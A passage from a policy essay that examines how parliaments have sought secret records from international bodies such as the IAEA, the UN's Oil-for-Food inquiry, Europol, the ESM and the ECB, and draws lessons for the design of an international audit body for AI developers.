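The PCAOB's rule needs the least adaptation for AI developers because it already applies to private firms. But it depends on a serious penalty for refusing inspection. China gave the PCAOB full access to its audit firms only after Congress threatened to stop American trading in the shares of those firms' clients. An international audit body would need the host state or a large market to make a comparable threat.

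ICAO's urgent notices could also work for companies. Instead of keeping aircraft out of their airports, governments could suspend their own use of a developer's models, and insurers or large customers might do the same. The public scores suit national regulators better than companies. A single score for a developer would hide too much, because a company can be excellent at testing for biological risks but careless about its internal agents.

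A public statement like the anti-torture committee's would probably affect a developer more than a hostile government. A developer's customers, investors and employees can leave, and it can't withdraw from a treaty as a government can. If the host state's law requires audits, the developer would have to move abroad to avoid them, which is difficult for a company that depends on large data centres. Governments can keep the committee's reports on them secret, but developers should not have the same right over audit reports. A government that withholds a report must at least answer to its parliament, while a private developer may answer only to a few large shareholders.

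The IMF's rule allowing deletion of market-sensitive material would need the most changes. A finding that a listed company's main model is unsafe is bound to be market-sensitive, so a developer could use the rule to delete the most important part of the report. Securities law already has a better approach for companies, which is to tell everyone at the same time. The audit body could keep a finding confidential until a fixed hour, then release it to the public and all member governments together so that no official or investor could trade on it first. Deletions would be limited to details that could help an attacker or a competitor, and each would have an expiry date.

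The presumption of publication transfers well to AI audits. If a developer has to object in writing to each publication, and the audit body discloses that the developer objected, readers will at least know to direct their questions to the developer.

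## Why are parliaments refused the records of international bodies?

Even an auditor that publishes most of its findings keeps some records secret, and legislators may need those records to judge whether it did its job. A parliament that asks for them faces three legal barriers. First, international organisations answer to governments, so a parliament usually has to ask its own ministers. Second, the law protects an organisation's files and staff from subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). Third, whoever supplied a piece of information can often veto its release. Legislators encountered all three barriers between 2005 and 2016, and only the US Congress obtained the papers it wanted.

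### Ministers stand in between

Ministers and diplomats sit on the governing boards of international organisations, receive the confidential reports and vote on the budgets. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained in its *Order of 13 October 2016* that representing the state in international organisations is generally the executive's job, because usually only the government has the staff and resources to respond quickly to events abroad. A parliament can question a minister about what she has received from the organisation, but can't normally summon the organisation itself.

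This works only if the government has the documents. In 2015, American legislators found that their government did not have two of the documents they wanted on Iran.

In May 2015, while the United States and five other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the U.S. Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. It required the president to send Congress any agreement within five days of reaching it. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* lists the recipients as four committees in each chamber and the congressional leadership. Congress had 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if the documents arrived during the summer. The law defined an agreement broadly, to include related side agreements and technical understandings.

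On 14 July, the powers and Iran concluded their deal, and Iran and the IAEA signed a road map for settling old questions about whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The public road map referred to two unpublished "separate arrangements". One concerned Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected past tests with explosives, and the other covered the remaining questions. President Obama sent Congress the main agreement on 19 July without the two arrangements.

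Yukiya Amano, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, met US senators in private on 5 August 2015 and declined to give them the texts of the agency's arrangements with Iran. He said he had a legal obligation to keep them confidential. The same obligation bars the agency from showing its arrangements with the United States to Iran's parliament.

The administration said it had no copies of the arrangements to give senators. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told them that officials had been briefed on the arrangements. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, said she had seen provisional versions but not the final ones. Officials offered to describe the contents in classified briefings, so senators had to rely on oral summaries from people who were trying to win their support for the deal. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said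 that most members left the meeting with Amano more worried about the inspections than before.

Two weeks later the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the Parchin arrangement, under which Iranians would collect samples at the site. Amano objected that such reports misrepresented the agency's role. In September Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored the process. The public learned of the arrangement from a leak, though some senators may already have heard about it in a briefing.

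The House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 in September that Obama had not complied with the review law. According to a Senate resolution reproduced by LegiList, the review period had never properly begun because Congress had not received the side agreements. In December, LegiList's *HRES 553* (2015) urged the president and the IAEA to submit them. The House sent that resolution to a committee, and neither it nor the earlier measures could compel the IAEA to do anything.

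The critics had a decent legal argument, since the law did mention side agreements. But the law required the president to send documents, and he said he had none to send. Any government could avoid a disclosure law this way by reading a document in someone else's office and not keeping a copy.

An AI audit body would create the same opportunity if it let host-state officials read sealed records only at a developer's premises. National law could prevent this by requiring any official who reads such a record to write a signed summary for a cleared committee. The committee would still lack the original, but it could hold the official accountable for the summary.

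### Inviolable files and immune investigators

A parliament might try to get the records directly from the organisation or its staff. The main obstacle is the inviolability of archives, which protects an international organisation's documents from search, seizure and compelled disclosure by states. Under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, this protection covers every document the UN owns or holds, wherever it is. UN officials are also immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Experts on UN missions have separate protection, which extends to their papers.

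These rules sensibly protect an organisation's files from its host state. The UN's headquarters are in New York, and without inviolability American prosecutors could search the files of an organisation to which China and Russia belong. An AI audit body with an office in California would need the same protection, because the host state would be one of the governments most interested in its files.

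But inviolability can also keep records from people with a strong claim to them. Jamil Sayyed, a Lebanese general, spent almost four years in detention without charge during the investigation of a former prime minister's murder. He later sought documents from that investigation. Naharnet's *U.N. Under-Secretary-General Asks Cassese Not to Grant Sayyed Access to Investigation Documents* reports that the UN's chief lawyer asked the president of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a court the UN had helped to create, not to give him access, citing the inviolability of UN archives.

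The US Congress tested these protections in 2005, during the scandal over the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. From 1996 to 2003 the programme let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Saddam Hussein's government took at least $10 billion through smuggling and kickbacks, according to the House Committee on International Relations' *The Oil-for-Food Program* (2005). In 2004, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to lead an independent inquiry.

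The inquiry also investigated Annan himself. A Swiss inspection company that employed his son had won a UN contract. Robert Parton, a former FBI agent, led the investigation into whether Annan had known about the company's bid. The inquiry reported in March 2005 that there was "not reasonably sufficient evidence" that he had. Parton disagreed and resigned, taking copies of many documents with him.

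The House committee subpoenaed him on 29 April. He handed over about 16,000 pages the following week, under threat of contempt of Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Oil-for-Food Inquiry Papers*. The UN maintained that he had immunity and did not have to comply.

The inquiry's legal position was uncertain. *Volcker Commission Wins TRO Quashing U.S. Congressional Subpoenas* (2005), a commentary on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, pointed out that the convention protects "officials" and "experts" differently, and that it was unclear whether the inquiry's staff were either. American courts had decided few cases on the point. The commentary's guess was that the UN would win, but that Congress might win if the State Department stayed out of the dispute.

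If Parton did have immunity, it belonged to the UN, so he could not waive it himself. Under the convention, the secretary-general decides whether to waive it, so Annan would have decided whether Congress could see evidence about himself.

Volcker's own case for secrecy was more persuasive. Witnesses had talked to his investigators in confidence, some of them in dangerous places, and he warned that lives could be at risk (*Volcker Says Congress Jeopardizing U.N. Inquiry*, Los Angeles Times). He asked the House committee to return the papers, but it did not.

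On 9 May the UN went to a federal court in Washington to stop Parton from disclosing anything more. The two sides agreed to a temporary order that barred Parton from further disclosures but did not apply to members of Congress or their staff acting officially. The order made no finding on the merits and did not quash the subpoenas, although the headline of the Opinio Juris commentary gives that impression. Its terms appear in a second order issued a week later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Granting the Plaintiff's Emergency Motion* (2005). In the second order, Judge Ricardo Urbina gave the UN the right to inspect and copy everything Parton had taken, so that it could decide which informants to warn. He took the danger to witnesses "very seriously" and thought the UN was better placed than Parton to reassure them.

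The court renewed the restraining order for a fourth time in June, according to JURIST's *Judge extends TRO on release of taken Oil-for-Food inquiry documents* (2005), and the parties settled in September. Under the terms reported in the Associated Press' *Deal Reached on Oil-For-Food Documents* (2005), Parton would give interviews to all three congressional committees that had subpoenaed him, and the UN would drop its claim that he had broken his confidentiality agreement. The House committee would return the papers, but only after publishing its own reports. No court ruled on whether he had immunity.

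The dispute gave Congress information that legislators need to judge whether an investigator is independent, and none of it would have endangered a witness in Iraq. Parton told congressional investigators that the inquiry had avoided a "more likely than not" standard of proof because of the consequences it would have had for Annan. He also said that Annan had received a summary of evidence that other subjects did not get. The inquiry replied that it had used the same standard for everyone. The House committee found the phrase "reasonably sufficient evidence" unclear and noted that the World Bank had just abandoned it as too vague.

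Few other parliaments could have done the same. Parton was an American citizen with the papers in the United States, so Congress could threaten him with prosecution. Congress also had financial leverage. In June, while the restraining order was in force, the House passed a bill linking American dues to reform of the UN. A Kenyan committee that wanted an AI auditor's papers would have neither advantage unless the auditor was in Kenya.

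Volcker did later answer questions from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but he told it that he was there to brief it "informally" (Volcker, 2005, *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker*). By describing the briefing that way, he could probably help the senators without conceding that they had a right to summon him.

A treaty could make such help less dependent on goodwill. Szasz and Ingadottir, in *The UN and the ICC*, recommended that the UN's agreement with the International Criminal Court include rules for requests that involved the UN's immunities, such as requests for access to its archives or testimony from its staff. An AI treaty could do the same for parliaments by stating who decides on a request and how quickly. When a request concerns the head of the audit body, the treaty should have someone else decide.

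### A supplier's veto

Intelligence services call originator control the "third-party rule". It can stop a parliament from seeing a record even when the record is held in the parliament's own capital and no international organisation claims immunity.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, encountered the rule in a case about bank data. Under an agreement with the EU, the US Treasury obtains data on international payments to trace the financing of terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each American request meets the agreement's conditions, but it "has no access to the data" that the United States then receives. A supervisory body of European data-protection authorities audited Europol's checks in November 2011 and wrote a report in March 2012.

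The supervisors gave the European Parliament only a public summary of the report. A member asked for the full text, and Europol refused in August 2012. In June 2013 she complained to the Ombudsman, who had a legal right to inspect the report and a legal duty to keep it confidential. Europol agreed on security arrangements for the inspection but said it first needed the US government's consent.

This requirement came from "technical modalities", working rules that the European Commission had negotiated with the Americans. The rules barred anyone from sharing information from the US Treasury with EU member states or others without the Treasury's written authorisation. This restriction covered even the types of messages the Treasury had requested. The Commission never submitted the rules to the Council or the European Parliament for approval.

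The United States refused to let the Ombudsman see the supervisors' classified report. It complained that they had drafted it without American knowledge or consent and then published a summary without permission, and said that more sharing might undermine trust. But the Ombudsman had not written the summary and was not proposing to publish anything. Emily O'Reilly, who had become Ombudsman in October 2013, met the American ambassador, got the same answer, and closed the case in September 2014. In O'Reilly (2015), *My decision in case 1148/2013/TN against the European Police Office (Europol)*, a letter to the Commission, she stressed that she had reached no conclusion on the substance because she had never seen the report.

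The American veto covered the whole report because it contained American information, even though a European body had written it about a European agency's handling of Europeans' data. O'Reilly called the way the Commission had adopted the rules a "democratic deficit" and suggested renegotiating them. She also noted that the United States and some EU countries let special committees of legislators read secret material, while the bank-data agreement gave the European Parliament no such role.

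An AI audit report could easily end up in the same position. Suppose auditors wrote 60 pages on a developer's security and quoted two sentences from an American intelligence briefing. Under similar rules, the United States could keep all 60 pages from every other country's parliament. The audit body could prevent this by putting supplied material in a separate annex and stating in its rules that whoever supplied it can veto the release of the annex, but not of the auditors' own findings.

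### Germany's target list

The German case was harder for the government to defend, because a committee of inquiry has a constitutional right to evidence. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had searched data from an internet hub for terms, or "selectors", supplied by its American partner, the NSA. In 2013 the press reported that this cooperation had affected Germans and EU offices. In March 2014 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up an inquiry, which asked the government for the list of selectors. The government refused in June 2015 because the United States had not agreed to its release. Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to court.

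The Federal Constitutional Court accepted much of their argument. It found that the committee's right to evidence in principle covered the list. A confidentiality agreement with another country could not by itself limit that right, because such agreements rank below the constitution. The government also could not treat parliament as an outsider, since both share responsibility for the welfare of the state and the Bundestag has its own secrecy rules, backed by criminal penalties. The judges even acknowledged that international cooperation partly separates intelligence work from democratic responsibility.

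But the court then ruled for the government, on three main grounds:

1. The list was not Germany's to dispose of. The third-party rule lets the supplier decide who counts as a third party, and the United States had decided that the committee did.
2. The government could reasonably predict that handing over the list would damage cooperation with American intelligence, on which it said Germany depended. Judges should review such predictions only to a limited extent, because the government has wide discretion in foreign policy.
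3. The government had told the committee as much as it could without revealing the secret itself. It had described how the cooperation worked and proposed an independent expert, who read the list and answered the committee's questions.

The expert's report included statistics on the selectors that the BND had rejected and described their targets in general terms, such as German embassies abroad and members of European governments. The court held that the expert's work did not satisfy the committee's right to the list, since he was not part of the committee. But his work contributed to the court's decision against disclosure. The judges thought the names of individual targets were mainly of "general and political interest" and not essential to oversight.

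That last point is open to doubt. A committee asking whether the BND should have noticed improper targets sooner would want to know how obvious they were, and the names could help show this. The first ground is also awkward because a supplier that dislikes parliamentary questions can declare the parliament a third party.

Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, complained to DW that large parts of what he called the BND's illegal practices would remain hidden. *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (2016), a critique on the German constitutional-law blog Verfassungsblog, objected that the court was turning the executive's capacity to act into a constitutional principle detached from democratic principles. The court answered another objection, that a government should renegotiate or end any cooperation that escapes parliamentary oversight, by saying that Germany could lose information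 it needed to investigate terrorism and other threats.

A few days later the same blog published a defence of the ruling. Verfassungsblog's *Selektoren-Beschluss des BVerfG* (2016) argued that people who want more oversight of intelligence should win a majority for it. This is fair advice about reforming the BND, but it is a less convincing answer to a committee of inquiry, because a parliamentary majority normally supports the government and has little reason to embarrass it. The German constitution obliges the Bundestag to set up an inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, so the drafters clearly did not mean to leave such questions to the majority.

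### What refusal protects, and whom

Defenders of refusal argue mainly that suppliers would otherwise stop sharing information. Carnegie and Carson's finding that states gave the IAEA more intelligence once it protected secrets better offers some support. But a public leak is much more dangerous to a supplier than letting a few legislators read the information under threat of prosecution, and the finding doesn't show that such limited access would deter suppliers. The German case offers more specific evidence, because American officials had announced consequences if the committee got the list. That threat was probably serious, but if courts always defer to such threats, suppliers will have a strong incentive to make them.

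Refusal can also keep an organisation's members on an equal footing. If the IAEA had given the US Congress its arrangements with Iran, Iran's parliament could have asked for its arrangements with the United States. An AI audit body with a hundred member states could get such requests from a hundred parliaments, some with hardly any rules for protecting secrets. China would not accept a system that let American legislators read about Chinese developers but did not let Chinese legislators read about American developers.

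In practice, members already had unequal access to information. American negotiators had seen provisional versions of the Iran arrangements. The German court observed that the intelligence committees of the US Congress have far-reaching powers, which extend even to sources and methods, so American legislators may have been able to read a list that German legislators could not. Under originator control, the countries that supply the most information have the most control over what other countries' parliaments learn. In frontier AI, those countries would be the United States and China.

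Governments can also refuse to release records by citing secrecy rules they helped to write. The Commission negotiated the American veto that later stopped the Ombudsman from examining how Europol applied the agreement. Governments may have their own conduct to hide too. JURIST's *Congress retaining UN Oil-for-Food documents for own investigations* (2005) reports that Volcker's inquiry found national governments and the Security Council partly responsible for mismanagement of the Oil-for-Food programme. A minister on the board of an AI audit body could vote for strict secrecy in private and later tell her parliament, truthfully, that the rules prevent her from answering.

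Governments can protect suppliers without giving ministers that excuse. Parliaments could see and debate all secrecy rules, including technical ones, before they take effect. A minister who refuses to release a document could be required to confirm that it exists, name the government or developer that objected, and show that she had asked for its consent. The German court already expects governments to make all reasonable efforts to obtain consent, and took into account that the committee had received regular reports on the talks with Washington. A developer's host state might still refuse, but legislators would know whom to press and could ask why their own government had agreed to the veto.

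## Which arrangements have let parliaments see secret records?

A parliament has most influence over an international organisation before its country joins, while the other member countries still need its consent. In 2012, before Germany joined a European rescue fund, its constitutional court stopped the fund's secrecy clauses from shutting out the Bundestag. Elsewhere, legislators have gained access to secret records through national laws, standing agreements and guarded reading rooms. Most of these arrangements restrict what legislators may say afterwards, so their value depends largely on how legislators can act on the records without disclosing them.

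### A condition set before ratification

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) lends to euro countries in financial trouble. Its founding treaty of February 2012 committed Germany to up to €190 billion and contained three secrecy clauses. Article 32(5) makes the fund's archives and documents inviolable. Article 34 binds board members, staff and anyone else who works for the fund to professional secrecy, even after they leave. Article 35(1) gives board members and staff immunity for their official acts and protects their official papers. Germany's finance minister sits on the board of governors, so he might have told the Bundestag that the treaty forbade him to explain a decision.

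On 12 September 2012, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) allowed Germany to ratify the treaty on condition that its payments were capped and that it ensured, under international law, that the three clauses would not prevent both houses of parliament from being fully informed. The judges thought the clauses were probably harmless, since they seemed intended to keep information from outsiders such as financial market traders, not from parliaments, which answer to citizens for the money. But other member states might read the clauses differently, because the treaty mentioned national parliaments only in an article on the fund's accounts. Germany therefore had to make clear that it would not be bound by any part of the treaty if its reservation proved ineffective.

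The same court ruled less favorably for the Bundestag in the 2016 case about the American target list. Germany depended on American intelligence then, whereas in 2012 the other countries needed Germany, which held 27% of the fund's capital and could prevent the fund from starting.

They agreed within about two weeks. On 27 September, representatives of all 17 signatories declared that the clauses did not prevent "comprehensive information to the national parliaments, as foreseen by national regulation", according to *Verdrag tot instelling van het Europees Stabiliteitsmechanisme*, an entry in the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank. They called this an essential basis for their consent to the treaty, and Germany ratified it the same day. *ESM und Fiskalvertrag*, Birgit von Pflug's note for the Bundestag, had explained that a purely political declaration would not be enough because it would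 not bind the other states.

The words "as foreseen by national regulation" mean each parliament gets only what its own law provides. Austria's law is more cautious than Germany's. Under JUSLINE's *§ 74g GOGNR*, part of the Austrian parliament's rules, ministers and members must respect the secrecy level the fund has given a document. The Austrian Parliament's *ESM Information Rules* at least require the minister to send a written assessment of a proposed loan two days before a committee discusses it. The Bundestag's research service compared national rules and found that Italy, Slovakia and Spain relied on parliament's general right to ask questions. Eight other countries had more detailed rules, though none as strict as Germany's. The service found little information on how any of these rights worked in practice.

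### What the Bundestag has received since

The German law that accompanied the treaty requires the government to inform the Bundestag continuously and as early as possible, and to hand over every relevant document it has. German representatives at the fund may not cite professional secrecy when the Bundestag, a committee or a member asks for information. A quarter of the budget committee's members can make the finance minister report to the committee if at least two parliamentary groups support them. The government also needs the committee's approval before voting at the fund for new secrecy rules or a new interpretation of existing ones.

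These rights come with power over loan decisions. Germany's representative must vote against any loan that the full Bundestag has not approved, and one vote against blocks it. In August 2015 the Bundestag approved a third loan programme for Greece, worth up to €86 billion, by 454 votes to 113.

Parliament also receives routine papers. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026), the agenda for a budget committee meeting on 6 May, lists a change to the fund's pricing guidelines on which members could comment until that day. The paper has the lowest German secrecy marking, but anyone can read its title and number on the agenda. All five parliamentary groups, including the opposition, had assigned a member to it. The law requires the committee's prior approval for a material change to these guidelines, so the finance ministry evidently considered this one minor, and members could read the paper and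 decide whether they agreed.

The government has been less forthcoming during negotiations. In June 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) ruled that the government had told the Bundestag too late about plans for the fund itself. The Greens, then in opposition, said they had to get details from their sister party in Austria, according to the Associated Press' *German court backs lawmakers' input on euro crisis*. In July 2015, before crisis meetings on Greece, the government did not tell the Bundestag its negotiating strategy on whether Greece should temporarily leave the euro. Almost six years later, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ruled this unlawful. The court reached a similar conclusion about the draft plan for an EU military operation in the Mediterranean (*Federal Government should have notified Parliament as early as possible*, 2022).

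Such rulings may help parliament in the next dispute, but an AI audit law would need a much quicker remedy because developers replace their models within months. The three rulings also rest on a constitutional right to information about EU affairs, which probably wouldn't cover a worldwide AI treaty. The Bundestag would therefore have to write its information rights into the law approving the treaty and keep them up to date. For example, when euro countries agreed to give the rescue fund new powers in 2021, a bill published by the Bundestag adapted its information rights to match.

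### A clause in American law

The US act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention gives congressional committees access to chemical inspection data. Section 6744 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code exempts companies' confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests. But officials must give this information to any committee or subcommittee with appropriate jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority-party member asks in writing. The committee need not hold a vote or explain the request, and the president's party can't block it.

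Members and their staff may not disclose what they receive unless a law requires or authorises it. Officials who leak it can go to prison for up to five years, and the section also applies to the OPCW's employees. The government may also publish information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but the company cannot veto publication.

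Another section of the U.S. Code also requires the president to report on inspections to congressional committees every year, in classified and unclassified form. The reports must include possible industrial espionage, misconduct by inspectors, and the names of companies that say they lost trade secrets. Congress could therefore learn whether the inspectors had kept secrets, which would interest legislators in any state that hosts an AI developer.

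This clause would be easy to copy for AI. In August 2026 Ro Khanna could only ask the administration why it was withholding reports on AI models. Under a similar clause, he could have demanded the reports in writing if his committee had jurisdiction. But the clause covers only what the US government has received, so it would not have helped the senators who wanted the IAEA's arrangements with Iran.

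### Closed meetings with the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since 2014. Its files include information that could cause a run on a bank. An EU regulation and a 2013 agreement between the ECB and the European Parliament set out what legislators may learn.

The chair of the ECB's supervisory board appears at public hearings of the European Parliament's economic committee, normally twice a year. The committee also receives a record of the board's meetings, with an annotated list of decisions. The record must be detailed enough for members to understand the discussion. For more sensitive subjects, the committee's chair can request a confidential oral discussion. Only the committee's chair and vice-chairs may attend, with two members of staff. Each participant signs a promise not to reveal what was said, and nobody takes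 minutes or talks to the press.

National parliaments receive the ECB's annual report on supervision and can request written answers to their questions. They can also invite a member of its supervisory board, along with the national supervisor, to discuss the banks in their country. An international AI audit body could accept the same duties, which would let legislators question it without going through a minister.

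This scrutiny seems to have had a modest effect. Adina Akbik's book *The European Parliament as an Accountability Forum* (2022) finds that the answers members received from the ECB and other EU bodies seldom led to a change of conduct. One exception came in October 2017, when the ECB proposed guidance on how much money banks should set aside for bad loans and members objected that the ECB was exceeding its powers. The final version, published the following March, applied later and stressed that the guidance was not binding. But the members won that argument in public, over a published draft. The closed meetings have no minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever changed anything.

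### Europol's joint scrutiny group

National and European parliamentarians have scrutinised Europol together since October 2017 through the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group. Each national parliament may send up to four members, whatever the country's size, and the European Parliament may send up to 16. The group normally meets twice a year and can question Europol's director. It also hears from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent official who monitors how EU bodies use personal data.

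Europol sends the group its threat assessments, work programmes and annual activity reports, subject to confidentiality rules. Members can ask for other documents, but formal access to classified ones is through the European Parliament. Members from national parliaments therefore have a right to question Europol's director but no equal right to read classified documents. Since 2022, two representatives of the group have also been able to attend two meetings of Europol's management board each year, without a vote. The group can publish conclusions, but Europol doesn't have to follow them.

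Early research on the scrutiny group, such as that by Ian Cooper and Valentin Kreilinger, deals mainly with how parliaments designed it and argued over its rules, with little on whether it has changed Europol's behaviour. A dispute over Europol's large data collections gives some indication. The data protection supervisor criticised Europol in 2020 for keeping data on people with no established link to crime, and in January 2022 ordered it to delete much of this material. The scrutiny group could discuss the problem, but only the supervisor could both inspect the data and issue an order. EU legislators then passed a law that let Europol keep some of the data, which suggests that parliamentary scrutiny doesn't always favour stricter control.

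### Reading rooms for a trade deal

During talks on TTIP, a trade agreement between the EU and the United States, legislators could read secret negotiating texts only in guarded rooms. At first, only a small group in the European Parliament could do so. Molly Scott Cato, a British Green member, wrote in the Guardian in early 2015 that she had to sign a document of about 14 pages and lock away her belongings, and that staff never left her alone with the papers. From December 2015, all members of the European Parliament could read the joint texts, which showed both sides' positions.

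Members of the Bundestag could not read the negotiating texts until February 2016, when the economics ministry opened a room with eight computers. The Bundestag's president, Norbert Lammert, had said the previous autumn that it would never ratify a trade treaty whose negotiation it could not follow. Members could stay for two hours under supervision and take handwritten notes, but they could not copy passages, use a phone or bring an adviser. The texts were only in English, and many were highly technical. Katja Kipping, a leader of the Left party, was not allowed to say what she had read, but she wrote after her visit that none of it had changed her criticism of the deal.

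In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages of the texts, after which anyone could discuss them. The talks stalled later that year, so members never got to apply what they had learned to a vote on a final treaty.

A reading room for AI audit reports should have longer opening hours, translations and a cleared technical adviser. Even a conscientious legislator will learn very little from two hours alone with a report on a developer's training environments. The audit body could still ban copies, but limits on notes are harder to justify if legislators can leave their notebooks in a safe and return to them.

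### Two German rulings against secrecy

In November 2017 Germany's constitutional court limited the government's use of commercial secrecy to withhold answers from parliament. In 2010 the Greens had asked to what extent managers of banks threatened with bankruptcy had received more than half a million euros in pay and bonuses from rescue funds. The government answered partially or not at all, citing its duty to protect companies' internal information and the sensitivity of financial markets. The Local reported that the court found the government had failed in its duty to respond, and that a possible loss of confidence in individual banks was not a sufficient reason for withholding answers. The court also ruled that a duty of confidentiality in a contract or an ordinary law cannot by itself limit parliament's right to ask.

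That principle would matter for AI because a government could otherwise sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer and then cite it as a reason not to answer questions in parliament. The court accepted that some answers may have to be confidential, but it expected the government to answer publicly as a rule, because members ask questions partly to inform voters.

Journalists and a press-freedom group challenged the law governing the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. In May 2020 the court struck the law down and required independent oversight with full access to the BND's files. It said that the third-party rule, which had kept the American target list from the Bundestag, must not obstruct this oversight. It also said that Germany should write its agreements with foreign services so that the overseers no longer count as third parties.

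The ruling did not give those files to members of parliament. The new overseer, the Independent Control Council, is a specialised body that can block unlawful surveillance at the planning stage. But a parliamentary panel elects the council's judicial members, and the council reports to the panel at least every six months. An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement, in which a small independent body reads everything and a cleared committee chooses some of the body's members and questions them.

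German courts still accept secrecy in some cases. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful application in Organstreit proceedings against ministry's refusal to name handler* (2021), a ministry did not have to tell an inquiry into the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market who had handled a confidential informant. Revealing a handler's name can put lives at risk.

### Comparing the arrangements

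| Arrangement | Who reads or listens | Who may speak | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag and the rescue fund | The full Bundestag or its budget committee | Members, except about classified details | A binding vote on how Germany votes |
| US chemical inspection data | Any committee with jurisdiction, on written request | Nobody, unless a law allows it | Questions to officials, new laws, budget decisions |
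| European Central Bank | The economic committee reads meeting records; its chair and vice-chairs attend closed talks | Nobody about the closed talks; any member at public hearings | Written answers and further questions |
| Europol scrutiny group | Up to 16 European and four members per national parliament | Members, within confidentiality rules | Non-binding conclusions |
| Trade reading rooms | European and national legislators | Members, in general terms only | A vote on the final treaty, had there been one |
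| Germany's Independent Control Council | Its members, who report to a parliamentary panel | The council, mostly in secret | Unlawful surveillance must stop |

The German arrangement for the rescue fund gives parliament the most power, because members can refuse consent even if they can't explain all their reasons. The American clause is the simplest to invoke and protects the opposition best. The Europol group is the most open to small countries but gets the least secret material.

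### When members may not repeat what they read

The main objection to all these arrangements is that legislators who must keep quiet can't hold anyone to account. The best example is Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who knew from serving on the Senate's intelligence committee that the US government was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that people would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't say what that interpretation was. Congress renewed the powers anyway. In March 2013 he publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans, and the director falsely denied it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked the evidence.

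Members who accept secrecy may also come to share officials' view of a problem, or officials may later claim that parliament knew and did not object. A legislator might sensibly refuse to enter a reading room so that nobody can accuse her of leaking something she worked out for herself.

Defenders of confidential access can cite the votes on the rescue fund. A member of the Bundestag who has read a restricted paper can vote against a loan, and if enough colleagues agree, the loan fails. Voters may not learn all the reasons, but the vote still constrains the government. Wyden had a vote too, but most of his colleagues had not studied the evidence. This is a reason to let more members read secret papers, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2012) recognised. Members had complained to the court about a law that let a panel drawn from the budget committee exercise the Bundestag's rights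 over rescue measures. The court ruled that the panel could replace the full Bundestag only for secret purchases of government bonds. The law on the permanent fund accordingly allows a small committee only where a purchase would fail if people knew that members were discussing it, and the government must give reasons.

Legislators can also have the power to make secret records public. Under a 1976 resolution, the US Senate's intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information in the public interest. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The Senate is not known to have overruled a president this way, but the possibility gives the committee some leverage with officials. The US Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the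 Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has less control over publication. It sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages after consulting the committee. It sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the report was not published until July 2020, after the general election. When a committee needs the government's permission to publish, the government may delay a report until it is no longer embarrassing.

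The objection is therefore strongest where members can neither decide nor release anything, as in the ECB's closed meetings. An AI treaty could meet much of it by letting a cleared committee publish its own verdict, in a few agreed phrases, without anyone's approval. The committee might state that it was satisfied with the government's response to an audit, that it was dissatisfied, or that it had been refused evidence it needed. None of these statements would help an attacker. If the committee kept reporting dissatisfaction or missing evidence, other members of parliament and journalists would have good reason to press the minister, even without seeing the file.

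### Legislatures without a developer

Most countries could not repeat what Germany did in 2012. If Kenya refused to ratify an AI treaty until its parliament had access to audit reports, the other members would probably go ahead without it. But smaller countries benefited from Germany's condition, because the declaration covered every signatory's parliament. A group of states that supports an AI treaty could insist on the same wording, ideally in the treaty itself. Four countries have joined the rescue fund since 2012, most recently Bulgaria in June 2026, and the Dutch register records no such declaration from any of them. They can probably rely on the 2012 declaration, but a clause in the treaty would make that certain.

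Kenya's parliament would then need a national law, like the American one, that gives committees whatever the audit body sends to the government. Such a law would cost little and need no other country's consent, but it would be useful only if the treaty also guaranteed every member government certain facts about each audit.

Legislators could also realistically be given a right to written answers from the audit body. They could ask whether a model used in Kenyan hospitals had an unresolved fault and when the developer expected to fix it. The audit body could usually answer without revealing a trade secret. Kenya could get similar information as a customer by refusing to buy AI services for its ministries unless the supplier discloses the status of serious audit findings. A small market has little leverage alone, but several governments could have more by using the same contract terms.

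Small legislatures could also share a scrutiny group. If the treaty had a hundred members with four seats each, the group would have 400 people, too many to question anyone properly. Regions could instead elect 30 or 40 members, with some seats reserved for countries that have no developer. A group this large, with legislators from rival states, would not get sealed records, and it should assume that anything it did get would leak. It would mainly question the head of the audit body in public and compare what different governments had told their parliaments. The German Greens, for example, learned about the rescue fund from Austrian colleagues because Austria's parliament had received papers that Germany's had not.

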